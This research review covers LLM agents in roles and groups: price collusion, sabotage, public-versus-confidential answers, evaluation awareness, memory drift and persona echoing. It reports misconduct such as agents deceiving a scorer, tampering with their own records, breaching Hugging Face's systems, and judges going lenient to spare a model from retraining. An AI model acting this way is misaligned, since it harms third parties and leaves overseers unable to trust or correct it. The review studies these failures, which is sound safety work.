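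The sabotage came from ordinary tasks that happened to be incompatible. None of these agents had a hostile role, and a label such as "helpful colleague" would not have predicted the sabotage. The goals don't fully explain the behaviour, since different models with the same incompatible goals reached such different outcomes. Anthropic tested only its own models and doesn't report a version with compatible tasks, which would show how much of the hostility arose just from sharing a machine with unfamiliar agents.

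### Sellers that did not compete

In another of Anthropic's experiments, the agents' goals were compatible, though a market designer would have wanted them to conflict. Between three and eight agents sold goods bought at the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition. If buyers go to the cheapest seller, each seller gains by slightly undercutting the rest, so in a single round the price falls to cost. But over many rounds, sellers can earn more by keeping prices high together, because a seller that cuts its price in one round can expect the others to follow in the next.

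Seller agents with a private channel began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one pointed out that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. They were labelled competitors, but they had been told to maximise profit, and colluding was an effective way to do that. If a builder needs the sellers to compete, their duties have to include setting prices independently.

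When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but the matching alone is weaker evidence, because sellers with identical costs would also arrive at the same price if they competed fiercely. Collusion would keep that price well above cost, but Anthropic gives no price levels.

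The sellers' cooperation also did not reflect a general tendency to cooperate. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone loses if all of them do. Although the agents could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. Anthropic's explanation is that agents with the same model and similar contexts tend to make the same choice, which can produce a price cartel in one game and mutual betrayal in another.

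### Personas against payoffs

Neither experiment shows whether a role or an incentive has the stronger effect, because neither varied the two separately. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, varied them separately using four small open models. In each game, an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen each chose between two actions without seeing the others' choices. The researchers gave the agents a short persona or none, and either showed them the full table of payoffs or left them to infer the incentives from a story.

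The study measured whether the four choices formed a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which no player could gain by changing only its own choice. In 41 environmental scenarios, the payoffs made it an equilibrium for everyone to choose the green action. In 12 economic scenarios, the equilibrium was for the factory to pollute, the government not to regulate, the activist to stay quiet and the citizen to buy cheaply.

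With personas, the models almost never reached the polluting equilibrium, even when they were shown every payoff. Without personas but with the payoff table, Qwen2.5-7B reached it in 65% of economic games and Qwen2.5-32B in 90%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B never reached it under any condition. So for the two Qwen models, the persona outweighed the payoffs, and Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that a designer who assigns personas is in effect choosing the simulation's outcome.

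The comparison does not support so strong a conclusion, because removing the persona also changed the goal. The prompt without a persona called the agent a player in a strategic game and told it to choose based on the payoff information. The 90% may therefore come from the new instruction as much as from the missing persona. Separating the two effects would require a prompt that keeps the persona and adds the instruction. Manoranjan and Gaikwad wrote such a prompt as one of seven variants and found that changing the variant alone gave more than two different outcomes per scenario on average.

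The personas don't explain the green choices very well either. With no persona and no table, all four models still reached equilibrium in over 95% of environmental games and almost never in economic ones. The industrialist's persona included a preference for profitability, yet in one economic game Qwen2.5-7B, playing this industrialist, listed the reasons to pollute and then chose clean production, citing long-term consequences and ethics. The tendency to choose green seems to come largely from the models themselves or from the stories, and the personas didn't remove it.

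Removing the personas did not make the Qwen models follow payoffs reliably either. In the environmental games, where the payoff table supported the green outcome, showing the table to Qwen2.5-32B without a persona lowered its equilibrium rate from 96% to 17%. The equilibrium rate is also a strict measure, because a single activist who always campaigns is enough to prevent the polluting equilibrium. In the economic games with personas, individual agents chose the green action only 20% to 59% of the time, which means many of them followed the payoffs even though the group as a whole did not.

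In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) kept the payoffs fixed and varied the persona and the model. An agent with a persona and a partner with a neutral prompt each chose to split or steal over 15 rounds. If both split, they got 3 points each. If only one stole, it got 5 and the other got nothing. If both stole, they got 1 each. The 20 personas included a trusting student, a cynic and a charming man who was always after profit. Both players split in about 74% of rounds. Two of the four models, phi4 and Ministral, split throughout most of their sessions, even though several personas were selfish or suspicious. The two Gemma models varied more. Analytical personas were the most likely to exploit the partner, but there were only two of them, and each persona played just one session per model and temperature setting.

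*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse experiment, which kept the personas the same and changed the payoffs. The researchers ran 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas on five commercial models. Each agent's prompt contained the line "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish" and told it to minimise its total penalty. Each player received 2 penalty points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one cooperated, it received 10 points and the defector received none. The researchers multiplied these penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Scaling every penalty equally doesn't change which choices minimise the total, so an agent that cared only about penalties would play the same way at every scale.

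When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more as "selfish" agents than as "cooperative" ones. At larger scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite showed the opposite pattern, as expected. For these two models, the effect of the personas therefore reversed with the scale of the penalties, which should have made no difference. The game was set in a criminal interrogation, where "cooperative" could mean helpful to the police. This may have contributed, but it would not explain the reversal. Every agent had one of the two personas, so the results don't show which persona moved a model away from its default behaviour.

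A one-word persona such as "selfish" leaves the model to work out what the word means in a particular game. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) used fuller personas, which combined an attitude to risk with a statement of what the agent intended to do when a choice was risky. Such a statement gives the model less to interpret, as a list of duties does.

In these experiments, neither personas nor incentives consistently have the stronger effect on behaviour. Their effects depend on each other and on the model, so an agent that kept to its role under one set of payoffs needs testing again when the payoffs change.

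### What agents write off the record

Relations between agents can create incentives without any payoff table. Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues (2026) studied these incentives in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* by comparing what an agent wrote to its partner with what it wrote in confidence. Two agents on the same model discussed a yes-or-no decision for five rounds. In one of the three scenarios, an early-career researcher and a senior coauthor had to decide whether to submit a paper before finishing all the checks. In another, a manager and a senior leader considered a promotion. In the third, an environmental group's policy director and the chair of its coalition considered whether to endorse a climate bill. The two roles leaned towards opposite decisions, but no prompt told the agents to win, persuade or agree.

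At each turn, an agent wrote a public statement, which its partner read, and an off-the-record statement, which the prompt described as confidential. Both statements began with one of the two possible decisions. The agent also answered fifteen survey questions in each channel. Only the public statements became part of the conversation that agents could draw on in later turns.

The study then changed the relationship between the agents. The baseline added nothing to the roles. Alignment-inducing conditions gave the researcher, the manager or the policy director a reason to agree with the partner. For example, the senior coauthor disliked rushed publications and would soon lead the committee deciding on the researcher's tenure. Persona-reinforcing conditions gave the same agent a reason to hold its position, such as a memory of delaying an earlier paper and seeing a rival group publish first.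 Each type of condition had one version about the past and one about the future. Ten models ran each combination of scenario and condition five times, for a total of 750 conversations.

The dependent agent, whose career or funding was at stake, gave different decisions in the two channels in 2.8% of turns at baseline, 0.5% with persona-reinforcing context, and 39.9% with alignment-inducing context. With the alignment-inducing context, the more powerful partner's decisions differed in only 0.6% of turns.

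Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues also report divergence and agreement rates for each model, which can be used to calculate how often the agent agreed only in public or only in confidence. Under the alignment-inducing conditions, the dependent agent agreed with its partner publicly in 49% of turns and confidentially in 18%, compared with about 2% and 3% at baseline. So the relationship affected the confidential answers as well, though much less. The public and confidential answers differed in 598 of 1,500 turns. The agent agreed only in public in 531 of these and only in confidence in the other 67.

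The table combines the past and future versions of the alignment-inducing condition. Its percentages are calculated from the same rates and are out of the dependent agent's 150 turns with each model.

| Model | Agrees publicly | Agrees off the record | Decisions differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 | 7 | 91 |
| Grok 4 | 75 | 9 | 78 |
| GLM-5 | 83 | 17 | 68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77 | 20 | 63 |
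| Qwen 3.5 397B | 30 | 19 | 23 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11 | 17 | 21 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 25 | 25 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 | 26 | 15 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25 | 21 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23 | 17 | 9 |

An agent may yield to pressure in both channels, so a small difference between them doesn't show that it resisted. When the pressure lay in the future, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's two decisions never differed, but it agreed with its partner in a third of turns in both channels, up from about a tenth at baseline. DeepSeek V3.2's decisions differed in 16 turns of the same condition, and in 14 of those it agreed with its partner only in confidence. One of its confidential answers gave as its "actual view" that the paper should wait, partly because of the senior coauthor's influence on tenure, so confidentiality evidently did not remove the pressure.

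### A hidden goal or a response to the wording?

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues call the pattern "latent objective emergence". They mean that a social consideration comes to organise the agent's answer even though the prompt never sets it as an objective. They don't claim that the off-the-record answers reveal what a model believes.

The wording of the confidential channel alone cannot explain the divergence, because the same wording produced almost none at baseline. In some answers, the agent also links its public decision to the relationship. In one run with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the manager was told in its prompt that the senior leader had once secured the manager's promotion. The manager opposed the new candidate in both channels on the first turn, then supported the candidate publicly for the rest of the conversation while still objecting in confidence. On the last turn, it explained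 that it had supported the candidate publicly partly to "honor my sponsor's influence".

But the pressure was openly stated in the prompt. According to the policy director's prompt, for instance, groups that had not considered the coalition's unity would probably not get funding. An agent that mentions funding in confidence may only be repeating what it has read. By later turns, the agent has also read its own public statements, and a request for a confidential comment invites it to explain why it changed sides. Its explanation may be a plausible continuation of the story without identifying what caused the change.

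Two of the three role descriptions, the manager's and the policy director's, include a sentence about which way the character would lean if the decision rested "purely" on the evidence or on the design of the policy. A promise of confidentiality could simply prompt the model to answer that hypothetical. This can't be the whole explanation, because the researcher's role description has no such sentence, and the scenario about the paper produced the largest divergence of the three.

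The survey answers suggest that the dependent agent's private view was not fully settled. Under alignment-inducing context, its public and confidential answers fell on opposite sides of neutral in only 6.6% of cases, compared with 2.6% at baseline. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reversed its decision between channels in 91% of turns, did this on only 19% of survey answers. Some questions, such as whether the partner was arguing in good faith, gave little reason for a reversal. But others covered the agent's confidence in its stance and the merits of the proposal, where an agent with a firm hidden position might have revealed it more often.

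A role can also produce this kind of divergence. The coalition chair's job was to promote the climate bill. Its decisions hardly ever differed between the public and confidential channels, but it sometimes admitted doubts confidentially that it left out of its public statements. Playing the chair, MiniMax M2.7 called the bill's weak enforcement a legitimate concern and added that "my role depends on maintaining coalition unity", a goal that came with the role.

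The evidence therefore supports the view that the manager responds to the combination of audience and relationship, but it does not establish that the manager has a hidden goal. A goal should also affect choices other than what the manager says in confidence. An experiment could give the manager a secret ballot that decides the promotion, or have the sponsor leave the company before the vote, and vary the wording of the promise of confidentiality in both cases. If the manager was protecting its career, its vote should change when the sponsor can no longer affect that career, whereas the sponsor's departure should make little difference if the manager was only responding to the word "confidential".

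## Does an agent play its role differently when it thinks it is being tested or watched?

Some of the agents that Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues studied gave one decision in public and another off the record. An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the builder of the editorial office tests how strict the skeptical reviewer is by giving it ten summaries in a row that each contain a wrong number. Ordinary submissions rarely look like that, so the model may take the batch for a test and check every figure for that reason. The builder would then learn how the reviewer behaves in tests, but the reviewer may treat routine submissions differently.

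Evaluation awareness is a model's judgement, right or wrong, that it is being tested. In this report, saying that an agent "believes" this means only that it writes or acts as if it were being tested.

Comparing a labelled agent with an unlabelled control removes any effect of test awareness that the two share. Suppose that in a test the labelled reviewer objects to 80% of flawed summaries and the control to 60%. If signs of a test raise both rates by 20 points, the rates in ordinary work are 60% and 40%, and the label still adds 20 points. But the label may itself make the model quicker to suspect a test, or make it react more strongly to one. The rates in ordinary work could then be 45% and 40%, and 15 of the 20 points measured would appear only in tests.

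An agent that recognises a test may also assume that a person will read its answers or that the scoring follows a particular rule, but each of these beliefs can occur without the others. An agent reviewing papers may think a batch is an automatic test that no person will read, or it may know that an editor reads every report in ordinary work. If it assumes that its score depends on agreeing with the final decision, it has a reason to accept a paper it doubts, whether or not anyone is watching.

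### What one sentence about testing can change

*Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how far a model's own values bias its answers, added a one-sentence note telling models that the prompt was part of an evaluation designed to test their behaviour. The bias fell sharply in almost all of the models that received the note, and their reasoning mentioned testing more often. The note caused the change, since nothing else in the prompt differed. But recognising a test may not have been enough to cause it, because models could also infer from the word "behavior" what would be judged.

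The wording of a prompt can affect whether a model thinks it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to produce a marker whenever it perceived a test. Saying in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker. Saying that the model was in deployment, meaning real use, had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also evaluate a deployed model. A builder who writes "you are now in production" may therefore leave much of the model's suspicion in place. Because the model was specially trained to produce the marker, the experiment shows how wording affects recognition of a test, but not how an ordinary model would act on that recognition.

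Signs of a test can make a model more or less careful. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes some models that refused harmful questions when they recognised a safety test, and others that complied because the task seemed hypothetical and without real consequences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that when harmful requests were presented as hypothetical, models mentioned testing about twice as often in their reasoning, and changes from refusal to compliance were about twice as common as changes the other way. An agent reviewing a paper could likewise become stricter if it suspects a test, because someone is grading it, or more lenient, because no real paper depends on its verdict.

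### Mentions of testing and their limits

Much of the research measures how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test. In 2025, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that such mentions rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. They also reported causal evidence that awareness of evaluation made models less likely to act covertly. The rise in mentions is not itself causal evidence, since the model may have recognised more tests or only written about them more often.

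*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) measures three things separately: whether a model's activations distinguish tests from ordinary use, whether the model mentions the difference, and whether changing the activations changes its behaviour. The first did not reliably predict the other two. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open-weight models it examined almost never mentioned being tested, even in scenarios built to provoke misconduct by agents. There, awareness depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the setting was, and it disappeared when the researchers removed system-prompt instructions to reflect on one's own thinking. Many role prompts contain such instructions, so a reviewer told to "question your assumptions about the situation" may be more likely to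 question whether the situation is real.

Apparent awareness of being tested can also be little more than recognition of a familiar format. When *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* varied format and context separately over 5,733 prompts, the best open model could barely tell tests from other prompts, with an AUROC of 0.622 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Llama 3.1-8B's score fell from 0.644 to 0.491, which is about chance.

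### Changing the recognition inside the model

Researchers can also try to suppress a model's awareness of being tested by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations or subtracting it, as with the persona vectors described earlier. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, so in principle it isolates the effect of recognising a test.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) steered two models' awareness of being tested to check whether they hid a tendency to protect themselves from replacement when they noticed a test. If they did, suppressing that awareness should have raised their self-preservation scores, but neither score rose. Strengthening the awareness lowered the score of Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B from 56.7% to 39.9%, while mentions of testing rose from 0.8% to 5.2%. This model may rarely have noticed the test without steering, which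 would leave little awareness to suppress. Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored 33.2% without steering and lower with steering in either direction (22.4% and 27.0%). The act of steering may have caused both drops, though this model's scores also varied a lot.

A more general difficulty with steering is that a direction extracted for one property can overlap with the direction that controls refusal. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out this problem. Steering may then change awareness and safety behaviour together without one causing the other. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) supports this concern with results from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Steering with features for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, increased evaluation awareness about as much as steering with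 features for scheming. Models fine-tuned to be more sycophantic also seemed better at detecting signs of a test. A reviewer that becomes strict in a test may therefore be doing what the examiner appears to want. If so, it might become lenient for an author whose wishes are equally clear.

### Tests of agents in roles and groups

An experiment to answer this question would give role-labelled agents the same work with and without signs of a test, and include unlabelled agents as a control in both settings. No such study seems to have been published, although the literature is large and recent enough that one could easily exist. Several studies come close.

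*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) studied models in the role of evaluator. Three models judged 1,520 responses that ranged from safe to openly harmful. The researchers kept the responses the same and changed one sentence in the system prompt about what would happen to the model that wrote them. Telling the judges that a low score would lead to that model's retraining or removal made them more lenient. In the worst case, their detection of unsafe content fell by 9.8 percentage points, a relative drop of 30%. Gupta and colleagues warn that inspecting the judges' reasoning would not be enough to detect this effect. The study varied the stated consequences of a verdict, not whether the judges thought they were being tested themselves.

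Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates on whether AI is conscious, each among four GPT-5.2 agents. Some agents were told that university researchers were observing and evaluating them, some that an automated auditor was, and some that nobody was. The main measure was the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. From the first round to the last, it rose by 24.9% under the researchers' observation and by 20.6% with no observation, a difference that was not statistically significant. The only significant difference in this measure was between agents observed by researchers and agents who had researchers as an audience but were told that nobody was monitoring them.

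Covas and Hidalgo Toledo see a sign that human observers affect agents more than automated observers do, but the difference is under three percentage points and not significant. Their notice to the observed agents also said that they were in a behavioural experiment and that the researchers were evaluating their ethics, so it did not test the belief in being watched on its own. The unobserved agents read that they were in a "sandbox", which also suggests testing. All four agents in a debate had the same instructions and no distinct roles. Their arguments were much the same in every condition, so the study shows at most a change of style.

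*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) gave agents distinct roles but did not vary their awareness of being tested or watched. In a simulated company, personal agents act for four employees who must divide two projects between them, and a fifth agent acts for their manager. Two employees, Alice and Carol, privately refuse to work with a third, Bob, although one of them has to. The agent for Dan, the product manager, chairs the discussion and presses for reasons. All five agents in a run use the same model. Taraz and colleagues ran the simulation ten times with each of seven open-weight models and searched the reasoning of all 350 agents for signs that an agent considered the situation artificial.

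A judge model first flagged 140 of the 350. Many of the flagged sentences correctly described the agents' world, for example by noting that a colleague's messages came from an AI assistant. After discarding those, Taraz and colleagues counted 90 agents that treated the situation, the people or the data as made up. Two DeepSeek models accounted for 71 of them.

Suspicion also varied with the role. Dan's agent suspected a test in 26 of 70 runs and the manager's in 11. Part of this gap may be chance, since Carol's and Alice's agents had interchangeable roles but suspected a test in 24 and 17 runs respectively. The manager's agent also had less to reason about, because it only had to deal with people who contacted it. Still, a gap like this could mislead a comparison between a labelled agent and its control.

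Agents that suspected a test were not clearly more or less honest than those that didn't. Among the agents of Alice and Carol, 34 of the 41 that suspected a test made false or misleading statements (83%), compared with 66 of the 89 that showed no awareness of one (74%). Most of this small difference is because the DeepSeek models both suspected tests and misled colleagues more often. Within each of those two models, suspicion made little difference. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

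An agent that suspects it is being tested may also guess what is being scored. One of Carol's agents wrote, "The test probably wants me to: NOT reveal the Bob reason publicly." That guess was at best half right, because the researchers also counted misleading excuses. Two agents that both believe they are being tested could act in opposite ways if one thinks the test measures discretion and the other thinks it measures honesty.

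### The Hugging Face incident

A mistaken belief about scoring had far larger consequences in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records on OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

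OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken in the specified way, and agents given these tasks began looking for ways around them. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

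As far as the investigators could tell, the agents' prompts contained only the benchmark tasks, yet a division of labour appeared within a day. One agent with a large remaining budget took over the notes of another agent with the same task and became a coordinator. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. It appointed other long-running agents as recruiters, which looked for agents near the end of their budgets and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but inform the group. Other agents acted as "owners" of shared resources, and any agent could veto certain proposals.

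One agent became a coordinator without being appointed, while the recruiters often received their role from another agent. Budget and timing seem to have mattered more than any difference in instructions. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may also have contributed.

The names of these roles would have been poor guides to the agents' character. When one agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. An observer who saw only the veto might have called its author the group's ethics officer, without knowing that an agent with the same handle had found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, passed them to the board and later discovered the first way into the company's servers.

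### A check that did not exist

The agents knew they were working on a benchmark, but this did not restrain them. Many recognised that the attack went beyond their task, but ethical concerns rarely stopped them. They also showed little interest in whether people were watching, as they often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but only rarely and weakly about hiding from humans. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to what other agents were doing, and none that tried to.

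The agents' beliefs about how they would be scored affected their behaviour much more visibly. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the required data without solving the tasks. But their instructions said that only the specified weakness counted, and they concluded from the benchmark's paper that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in any other way, so they set out to deceive it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, and the answers would have passed anyway. Wijk and colleagues estimate that efforts to deceive the scorer made up most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack began, and that the attack itself was mainly a search for information about the scorer. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their own records, and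 about 7% of the transcripts contained small alterations.

These findings come from six days of work on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. It made errors, often adopted the view of the agent it was reviewing, and was one of the two models in the incident. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI, which could also redact non-public information. They could not run the internal model themselves, and their remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

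### Did reasoning about the scorer cause the behaviour?

Most of the evidence for the agents' motives is their written reasoning, which can accompany an action without causing it. The draft report *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) cites an experiment in which Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added sentences about evaluation to the reasoning of open-weight models or removed them. The models' behaviour changed little. If the same holds for the agents in the incident, removing every sentence about the scorer from their reasoning might not have stopped them.

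The records of the attack are also consistent with other causes. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, but also 25 as following a direct assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help peers. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during that period joined quickly. The board was full of messages about the scorer, so a new agent would probably write about the scorer whatever its reason for joining. One agent gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it", without mentioning scoring.

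The agents' belief in a check explains some of their conduct that company and impossible tasks do not. Agents that had already seen an illegitimately obtained answer thought the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did next. Recruiters argued that these agents should therefore sacrifice their runs, and several agreed. Other agents warned newcomers not to look at the answers to their own tasks. Neither practice makes sense unless the agents expected something to read the transcripts. The belief therefore probably shaped much of the work on the board, even if it had less effect on individual agents' decisions to join the attack.

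This is compatible with the finding that edits to reasoning have little effect. The agents got the idea of a strict scorer from their instructions, the benchmark's paper and one another's messages, which all stayed in their context whatever they wrote in their reasoning. In *Value Leakage*, too, text in the prompt changed the answers. Rerunning the same tasks with an accurate description of the scoring would test whether the belief in a strict scorer caused the behaviour. If it did, agents should submit the answers they have and stop. If they still build tools to deceive a scorer that they know does not read transcripts, something else is the cause.

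## What do memory and a long conversation do to a role?

The Hugging Face agents kept planning around a strict scorer partly because messages about it stayed in their context. A role label is in the same context, and it makes up a smaller share of what the model reads as the task gets longer.

A language model retains nothing between calls, so an agent's memory is whatever text its harness supplies again. Most of this text is the context, the growing record of messages and tool results that *Slipstream* (2026) describes as the agent's working state. A context has a maximum length, and accuracy tends to fall as it grows, even when it still contains all the relevant information. Many harnesses therefore use compaction, in which a model writes a summary that replaces the original text. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both do this, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon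 LLM Agent Serving* (2026). Persistent memory consists of notes that the harness stores and supplies in later sessions.

### A reviewer that remembers the author

Suppose the skeptical reviewer has handled one author's summaries for months. Within a session, its context fills with friendly exchanges and its own earlier verdicts, and hiding those verdicts could change the next one. If the harness leaves the system prompt alone when it compacts the context, the label survives. But an instruction the editor gave halfway through the session, such as "never accept a figure without opening the table", exists only in the conversation, and the compacted summary may omit it. Much of a reviewer's role consists of instructions like this about how to work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in real sessions between users and agents, compaction dropped instructions about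 how to work and what not to do six times as often as specifications of what to build.

Stored notes can change the role more thoroughly. The reviewer might first record that it checked three of the author's figures in March and found them correct. A later summary shortens this to "the author's figures are reliable", and the next one to "the author has always been right". *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summaries can make stored knowledge less accurate in this way. *Voice Agents* (2026) calls it "provenance loss" when a summary obscures a statement's source, its date or a later correction.

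The "always right" note may also reflect only the reviewer's own leniency. If the reviewer accepted ten summaries without opening their tables and recorded ten successes, the note means only that nobody checked, yet it makes the reviewer more likely to accept the next summary unchecked. A note such as "the March summary overstated the speed-up, check the table" would preserve the reviewer's role better than the label alone.

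Experiments on persistent memory suggest that such notes matter, although they do not test reviewers. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents with biased memories to agents with neutral ones. Tool use deteriorated in 38% to 83% of cases with biased memories, depending on the model, and in 5% to 12% with neutral ones. Neutral memories also add text, so the extra text was not the main cause. Even a small share of biased memories could produce nearly the full effect.

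Adding a correction to an agent's memory may not stop it from using the outdated information. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions although it had all the evidence it needed. Two judge models agreed that it had used an outdated value in 16 of the 36. Human annotators tended to attribute failures to outdated values less often, but a reviewer could evidently read the notes "always right" and "wrong in June" and still act on the older one.

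Restoring the original prompt may not undo the effect of memory either. *Layered Mutability* (2026) changed two sentences of an agent's self-description, let the agent accumulate 50 memories, and then restored the description but kept the memories. In one run, the agent's answers still differed from the original ones nearly as much as before the restoration. The memories must have caused the remaining difference, since the rest of the prompt was the same as at the start. They may have carried over the changed self-description, or merely introduced new topics. A comparison with memories accumulated under the original description would help to show which.

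### Does the label's effect fade?

Role drift is a departure from the role that grows over time, so measuring it takes at least two points in a conversation. It also takes an unlabelled control. Let *L*ₜ be the share of flawed summaries to which the labelled reviewer objects at turn *t*, and *U*ₜ the same share for the control. The label's effect at that turn is

*E*ₜ = *L*ₜ − *U*ₜ.

Suppose *L* falls from 80% to 65% over twenty turns. If *U* falls from 60% to 45%, the reviewer has become more lenient, but the label still adds 20 points. If *U* stays at 60%, the label's effect has fallen from 20 points to 5.

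*Persistent Personas?* (2025) compares models given a persona with a control, the same models without one. Over long dialogues, the models with a persona became less faithful to it, and their answers to a personality questionnaire moved towards the control's, especially when the dialogue had a goal. They also became safer, again approaching the control. Their accuracy on a general test of instruction-following mostly showed no significant change, so a general loss of ability does not fully explain the decline in fidelity.

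*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues that found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues suspected that the growing conversation gradually outweighs the system prompt in the model's attention, which determines how much each earlier token affects the next one.

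How well an agent keeps its role depends on its conversation partner as well as the length of the conversation. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) assigned each of two agents a high or low level of five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, in *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?*, presented at the EMNLP conference. Judge models then read the conversation and tried to infer the assigned levels. How well the agents maintained their traits varied significantly with the combination of models and the setting. A mismatch between the assigned and inferred levels could mean that a trait faded or that it never appeared, so the result concerns consistency more than drift.

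### Taking on somebody else's identity

An agent can also adopt a role that its prompt assigned to someone else. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) described an early form of this in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*. They gave national personas to groups of five GPT-3.5 agents and privately asked each agent for its opinion on international affairs before and after the group debated or collaborated.

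Baltaji and colleagues counted an agent as conforming when it agreed with its teammates during the discussion but gave a different opinion in private both before and after. Some agents that spoke first changed their opinion after learning only who the other participants were. Confabulation meant that the final opinion matched neither the agent's first answer nor anything in the discussion. This happened in 15.59% of final opinions after debates and 8.85% after collaboration. Some of it may be random variation, which asking agents twice without a discussion would reveal. The third failure was impersonation, where an agent spoke as a member of another nation, usually because the previous message had mentioned that nation. This occurred in 3.12% of debate messages and 0.26% of collaboration messages, even though agents in debates were instructed to stand firm.

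GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but newer models showed a similar failure in commercial conversations. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had customer agents negotiate with seller agents over hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies, giving the two sides partly conflicting goals. They combined 22 customer settings with three sellers and ran more than 2,500 conversations, including some between doctors and patients. GPT-4o classified each completed conversation by whether an agent had abandoned its identity and taken on its partner's. Its labels matched those of human annotators in 91.1% of a sample of 150 conversations.

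Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% across models in the commercial settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate was consistently high, at 64% to 73%, and GPT-5's was consistently low, at 2% to 10%. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply negotiations. Reasoning reduced the average rate only slightly, from 37.7% without it to between 32.7% and 32.9% at low, medium and high effort. A prompt that told customers they were not responsible for the hotel's success did not fix echoing in the models that echoed most.

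A customer agent can start talking like the seller and still do its job. In one conversation, the customer accepted a room at $140, the hotel confirmed the booking, and the customer then replied "You are all set, Mr. Smith!", too late to affect the price. In another, a dealer offered a car for $35,500 and a camera for $500 more. The customer, talking like a salesman, "offered" both for $35,000, and the dealer agreed, which saved the customer $1,000. Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that echoing undermines an agent's objectives, which seems plausible in general, but whether it did so in a given case depends on the terms of the deal.

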